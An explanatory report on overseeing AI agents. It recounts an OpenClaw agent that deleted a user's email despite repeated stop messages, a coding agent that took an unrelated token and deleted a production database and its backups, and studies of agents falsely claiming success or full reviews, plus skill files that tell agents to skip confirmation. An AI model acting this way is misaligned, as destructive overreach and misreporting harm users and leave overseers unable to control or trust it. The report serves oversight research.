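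In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that compaction condenses a long conversation to make room for more. Compaction can also make Claude Code's classifier lose an instruction.

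Compaction is Yue's own diagnosis, but it would explain why the agent waited for her approval in the test inbox and not in the real one. If she is right, weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to make the agent lose her instruction. The Singapore Consensus recommends loosening approval rules for agents that have proved reliable, which carries the same risk if the real job differs from the trial.

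Yue noticed the deletions while they were happening. Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, and at 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that". At 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list.

She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on. The deletions ended only when she killed all the processes on that computer, as she later told the agent in an exchange reported by IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

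Yue spent most of her response time trying to stop the agent. She had assessed the situation by 6:01, but the agent was still running more than a minute later. A stop message works only if the model reads and follows it, whereas killing the process makes the operating system end the program regardless of what the model would have done next.

Yue thought she had set up per-action approval. When the instruction disappeared, she was left monitoring with a veto, and she got no notice of the change. The veto also didn't work from where she was.

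If OpenClaw had required her approval for each deletion, she would almost certainly have refused to trash most of her old mail. She could also have prevented the deletions by letting the agent read her mail but not delete it, which Gmail allows and which was all the agent needed to make suggestions. The agent later promised that it wouldn't happen again, but that promise is text in a conversation, and the next compaction could remove it too.

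### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The time from command to loss is known precisely for a third incident, but not for these two. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder described the incident in detail (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*), as did Railway, which hosted the database (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

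The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. To do so, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, and nine seconds later the live database had been deleted, along with the backups stored in the same volume.

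The monitor in the laptop example, who needs 10 seconds to stop an agent, would have been one second too late. Even a faster monitor probably could not have recalled the request. But searching unrelated files for a token is odd, so a person watching closely might have stopped the agent before it sent anything.

An approval prompt might not have helped much. The request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, which didn't show whether the volume belonged to staging or production. A reviewer who knew the agent was working on staging could easily have approved it. A prompt that read "delete the live PocketOS database and its backups" would have been hard to approve by accident.

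### Instructions and enforced limits

In all three incidents, the written instructions allowed much less than the software did.

| Incident | What the person had asked for | What the software allowed | A limit that would have prevented the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No changes without permission | Changes to the live database | A separate development database |
| OpenClaw | Suggestions only | Deleting mail | Permission to read mail but not delete it |
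| PocketOS | No guessing; no destructive commands without a request | Deleting any volume in the account | A token that worked only for domains |

The instructions failed for different reasons. Replit's agent acted against instructions that it still had, or could at least quote afterwards. OpenClaw's instruction seems to have dropped out of the conversation. At PocketOS, one of the rules the agent later quoted banned destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, so it didn't literally cover deleting a database volume. Better models may reduce all these failures, but anyone who relies on an instruction still depends on the agent to keep it, follow it and apply it to cases nobody thought of.

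As Crane put it, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." (A system prompt is a developer's standing instructions to a model.) An agent without a password for the live database can't delete that database, even if it has forgotten or misunderstood its instructions. Claude Code's classifier falls between instructions and access limits, because software enforces its decisions but a model makes them.

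Enforced limits can fail too. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. People who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had to confirm the deletion and had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its request through a different route that had neither safeguard. Protecting only the route that staff normally use leaves the data exposed to an agent that looks for others.

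Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway let users restrict what a token could do. Crane wrote that it didn't. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, although the setup process didn't make it obvious which one to choose. If Abdelwahab is right, Crane could have used a narrower token but didn't know that he had to choose one.

### Instruction files that loosen oversight

Agents also follow instructions that their users did not write. A skill is a reusable file of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs it, and people copy skills from one another. In October 2026, *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) examined 1.53 million skills written in English from public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Sanko and Tian searched for phrases about oversight, such as "without asking", and classified the matching passages, some by hand and the rest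 with a program.

In a hand-labelled sample of 1,600 passages that matched the search, 36.4% tightened human oversight, 13.3% loosened it, and the rest did neither. The program found at least one loosening instruction in 5.8% of the skills, or about 88,000, and at least one tightening instruction in 16.9%. Both counts are probably too low, because the search missed many phrasings.

Most of the instructions that loosen oversight seem to be there for convenience. A typical one tells the agent to add "--yes" to a command so that an installer runs without waiting for confirmation. But 70.1% of them apply in all circumstances, rather than only in limited ones such as automated tests. They are also more common where mistakes could do more damage. Among skills with similar amounts of text about oversight, those that run shell commands, install software or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8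 times the odds of containing a loosening instruction.

A skill can cancel a checkpoint that exists only as an instruction. If a user has written "ask before deleting" and a skill adds "proceed without asking", the model receives both instructions, and no outside software decides which one applies. If software enforces the checkpoint, a skill can't remove it but can include instructions for getting around it, such as using the "--yes" option. A confirmation that the agent can answer for itself therefore offers little protection. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

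Sanko and Tian measured what skills contain, so their figure of 88,000 is not a count of cases in which an agent acted without permission. Some agents may ignore an instruction to proceed without asking, just as Replit's agent ignored eleven instructions to stop.

### How undo lengthens the harm window

Limits prevent some deletions, and backups and undo give people more time to notice the others. Crane publicly alerted Railway within 10 minutes of the deletion, but the harm had taken only nine seconds. Railway now delays deletions from any route by 48 hours, so a person who responds in 10 minutes would have almost two days to spare.

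Railway eventually recovered the data, which Crane announced on Monday 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). But on the Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payments and emails. The later recovery couldn't undo that disruption, so the harm window was much shorter for the business than for the data. An undo button that worked within minutes would have protected both.

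How long a company keeps its backups determines how late someone can notice a deletion and still recover the data, and how often it makes them determines how much data is still missing afterwards. If a company copies its database every 6 hours and keeps each copy for 30 days, someone who discovers a deletion within 30 days can restore the data but loses up to 6 hours of new entries. The most recent backup that Crane could restore himself was three months old, so the restored database was missing three months of reservations.

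A backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. Railway kept the ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so the request that deleted the data also deleted the backups, or at least made them look unavailable. Railway now delays deleting backups as well. It also keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster.

People also need to know that they can undo a deletion. Lemkin could have restored the database as soon as he lost it, but the agent told him that he couldn't. If the command in Yue's case did what its comment described, it moved the emails to Gmail's trash, where they normally stay for 30 days, so she may have had more time than her dash to the computer suggests. Stopping the agent quickly still left her with fewer emails to sort through.

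### What the incidents can't show

Incidents like these do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agent sessions produced them or how many similar cases went unreported. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases of agents causing damage without an attacker. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if those cases came from a million sessions, but about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Cyera sells software to prevent such damage, so it has a reason to look for such cases.

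The cases that become news are also unusual. Yue's lost emails became news because of her job, and Lemkin was already posting about his project. Some reports are hard to check. In September 2026, a developer wrote that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

Such reports also cannot show which arrangement catches the most failures, because people usually have nothing to post about when they refuse a dangerous command at a prompt or when their agent tries to delete a database but lacks the password.

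## Reviewing an agent's finished work

Lemkin and Crane learned within minutes that their data was gone. A silent defect, like the old March figures in the budget spreadsheet, can go unnoticed for much longer. The agent has already stopped by the time someone reviews such work, so the reviewer can take an hour over it. If nobody uses the work until the reviewer accepts it, the reviewer has the same power to refuse as someone answering an approval prompt. But reviewers often see no sign that something is wrong.

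### Code that passed its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people review finished code. The 36 participants had at least basic programming skills and were given six short Python tasks. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and run a set of automatic checks. The code had to pass these checks before participants could move on, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

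The researchers decided beforehand what the agent would produce. In each round of three tasks, one function was correct, one had a defect that made the checks fail, and one had a silent defect but still passed them. Participants saw their results for the first round before starting the second.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. Their average confidence on those 43 tasks was only slightly lower than on the ones they got right, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would reveal little.

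### A refund that never reached the total

One function had to work out each member's bill by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's version treated a refund as a cancellation, so it ignored refunds too. Some invented amounts show which tests would expose this:

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
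| Approved charge of $40, cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 |
| Approved charge of $40, refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

To find the defect, a reviewer has to test a refund or read the line of code that handles refunds. Testing a cancelled charge is reasonable, but it doesn't reveal the defect because the agent's code passes that test.

People fixed this defect most often, in 9 of 12 attempts. Only one person in 12 fixed a function that was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, so a class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00 became a single booking. Participants were about as confident in this function as in the others. The success rate varied so much between defects that the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which ones the researchers planted.

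In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more than trust the automatic checks, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. Of those 40 attempts, 35 produced evidence of the defect, 30 led the participant to recognise it, and 26 ended with a fix. Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Most of the failures therefore came from not knowing what to test. Some participants just reran the supplied example. Some asked the agent to "check" its code, which left the agent that had made the mistake to choose what to check. In five attempts, the participant had evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

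Participants did better in the second round because they chose better tests and understood the results better, not because they checked more often. They had also just seen which of their solutions had failed, and one said this made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". Reviewers at work rarely get feedback this quickly, so the first-round result probably better reflects ordinary reviewing. But another participant said the tasks felt low stakes and that they would check serious work more carefully.

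### Skill, time and a recent failure

Participants with more programming skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that knowing how to code matters more than knowing how to use the agent, which is a problem for people who use it to build things they couldn't write themselves.

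Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so telling reviewers to spend five more minutes might not help much. In the successful attempts, participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

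A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came right after a task that had failed its checks, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Another reason for caution is that 9% is lower than we would expect if the extra care had simply worn off after a correct task. People fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure, so the rate should have returned to roughly that level. Perhaps a success straight after a failure makes people less careful than they were at the start, but with six people the difference could easily be chance.

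### A clearer display and more confident mistakes

Reviewers might catch more errors if they could see how the agent reached its result. Agents usually leave a trace, a record of their steps in text and screenshots, but it can be very long. After watching people miss the agent's errors in the aquarium task, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested better ways of displaying the trace. In two further studies, each with 12 people, participants judged whether an agent's finished answer was correct.

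The first of these studies compared three summaries of the trace. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because the sequence of steps can look sensible even when the agent carried one out badly.

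The final study combined the checklist with the full trace and compared this display with the ordinary trace. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants made 35 correct judgements out of 48 (72.9%) with the ordinary trace and 37 out of 48 (77.1%) with the combined display.

Based on the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display led to two more correct judgements only because people rejected two correct answers when using the ordinary trace and none when using the new display.

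When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one, although the study was too small to rule out chance. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed, because reviewers saw a tick wherever the agent had recorded that it met a requirement, even if the record was wrong.

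Evidence from the work itself may be more useful. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) altered programs so that they still passed their existing tests but no longer behaved as documented. In an illustrative case, a program that should count only exact matches as correct also accepts answers with a similar meaning, which changes what its score measures. Grouping related pieces of code and linking them to the written requirements generally helped AI models find the changes and the code responsible. The study didn't test whether this would also help people.

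### What "done" is worth

Many reviewers start with the agent's message saying that it has finished. In *CURA* (2026), Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues compared an agent's finishing messages with the results of 361 computer tasks, such as editing documents and changing settings. The agent failed 71 tasks. It reported success on 64 of these, and in 61 of those 64 reports it mentioned no obstacle. In six of the other seven failures the agent ran out of steps, and in one a content filter stopped it. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it.

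A reviewer could learn almost nothing from these claims of success. The agent claimed success in 331 runs and was right in 267 of them (80.7%). A reviewer who ignored the claims and knew only the agent's overall success rate would have put the chance of success at 80.3% (290 of 361 runs).

The agent's reasoning during the task was more informative. In one failed run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles," and later declared the task done. Kumar and colleagues built an automatic alarm that checks for signs such as these remarks, unusual screen changes and heavy use of text. At one setting, it detected 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs. But it detected none of the failures in document and media-player tasks. The failures it missed were usually quick, and the agent showed little sign of trouble before confidently claiming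 success.

Giving the work to a second agent for review can create the same problem again. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on 12 different models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unopened. The test was lenient, since seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. Of these incomplete reviews:

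- 52.8% included a false claim that the agent had read everything;
- 27.5% didn't mention the gap;
- 19.6% admitted it.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A person who trusted the claim would have had no reason to look for those defects.

Agents' reports of ordinary programming work are also unreliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2%. Many of these claims appear alongside work the agent really did. One agent had to update a pull request. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the pull request was unchanged. The tests showed only that the code worked,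 and the user discovered the problem by looking at the pull request itself.

AI models that judge other agents' work can be misled in the same way. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that these models treat confident wording as evidence of success, even when the agent's actions have failed. Human and AI judges both need to check the file, database or pull request directly.

### Explaining a failure and preventing one

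After discovering a failure, a reviewer can go back through the trace to find what went wrong. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether AI models that do this well are also good at preventing failures live. No people took part, so the results are evidence only about model supervisors.

Canale and Soulis used a simulated online shop, where an agent issued refunds, sent emails and corrected stock records. After a run failed, another model chose one step and proposed a different action for it. The researchers tested the proposal as follows:

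1. They restored the shop to its exact state just before that step.
2. They replaced the agent's action with the proposed one and let the same agent continue alone, five times.
3. They restored the shop again and repeated the process with the agent's original action.

The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original. The subtraction matters because an agent may succeed on another attempt without help.

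In one run, an agent handled a customer's refunds correctly but sent an incomplete email about them. Seven models proposed a better email. The agent completed the task in all five attempts with the better email and in one of five with the original, so each of the seven models scored +80 percentage points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier. When restarted from that step, the agent failed all five times with the changed refund but succeeded three times out of five with the original, so that model scored −60.

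In the live version, the supervising model saw each irreversible action before it ran and could let it proceed or replace it. This is per-action approval, except that the supervisor could intervene only once per run. The supervisor didn't know whether the run would fail.

GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored +45.2 points when diagnosing failures after the runs had ended, placing fifth of 13 models in a leading group whose scores were too close to rank reliably. When supervising the same 62 failing runs live, it scored +30.6, the lowest of the five models tested in that role.

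It intervened in every failing run, but tended to do so too early and too indirectly. In 81% of these interventions, it made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, instead of correcting the pending action. The other supervisors did this 41% to 48% of the time. An agent that has just reread the refund policy can still issue the wrong refund 20 steps later, after the supervisor has used its only intervention. When it diagnosed the run afterwards, the model could see the wrong refund and replace it directly.

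Canale and Soulis did not test this explanation separately. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the only one of four models with a clear gap between the two roles, and one of the others scored slightly higher on live runs. Still, anyone choosing a model to supervise agents should test it on live runs, because a model that explains a past failure well might not have prevented it. A human monitor can usually interrupt more than once, so the same mistake might do less harm.

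### How an early error reaches the finished result

Correcting an agent's last wrong action may not be enough if the cause lies much earlier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who read only the last few turns would see that the agent was waiting for a reply, but not that it had asked the wrong person.

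Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. For most of these runs, they could compare where the error entered with where it showed. In those runs, the error typically entered 18% of the way through and took another 67% of the run to show. In a 50-step run, that would mean a mistake at step 9 and more than 30 further steps before anyone could see its effect in the result.

Typically, an agent writes a wrong belief into its plan or notes and passes it to another agent, and one of them acts on it. Each later step may look reasonable on its own, as with the emptied archive.

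In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify gyms noted that their distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did change their plans, they usually changed the next action but kept the wrong belief, so the problem came back.

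Wang and colleagues also assessed which checks could have reached the error in each run:

| Check | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A goal, limits and acceptance criteria fixed at the start | 67% |
| Comparing the agent's beliefs with the actual files or web pages before it acts | 43% |
| Rules for stopping a run that is getting nowhere | 40% |
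| A recorded source for every fact the agent stores | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

These figures come from Anthropic's Claude, which judged from the traces what each check could have caught. The researchers have not yet compared its judgements with human ones. Nobody reran the tasks with the checks in place to measure actual catch rates, and the original runs had no human overseers. Still, the low figure for tests fits the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which every silent defect passed the automatic checks.

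Going back to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. Correcting the finished work has the same limitation. A reviewer who spots the wrong figures for March can fix them by hand, but if the agent still treats the older spreadsheet as current, it will get April wrong too.
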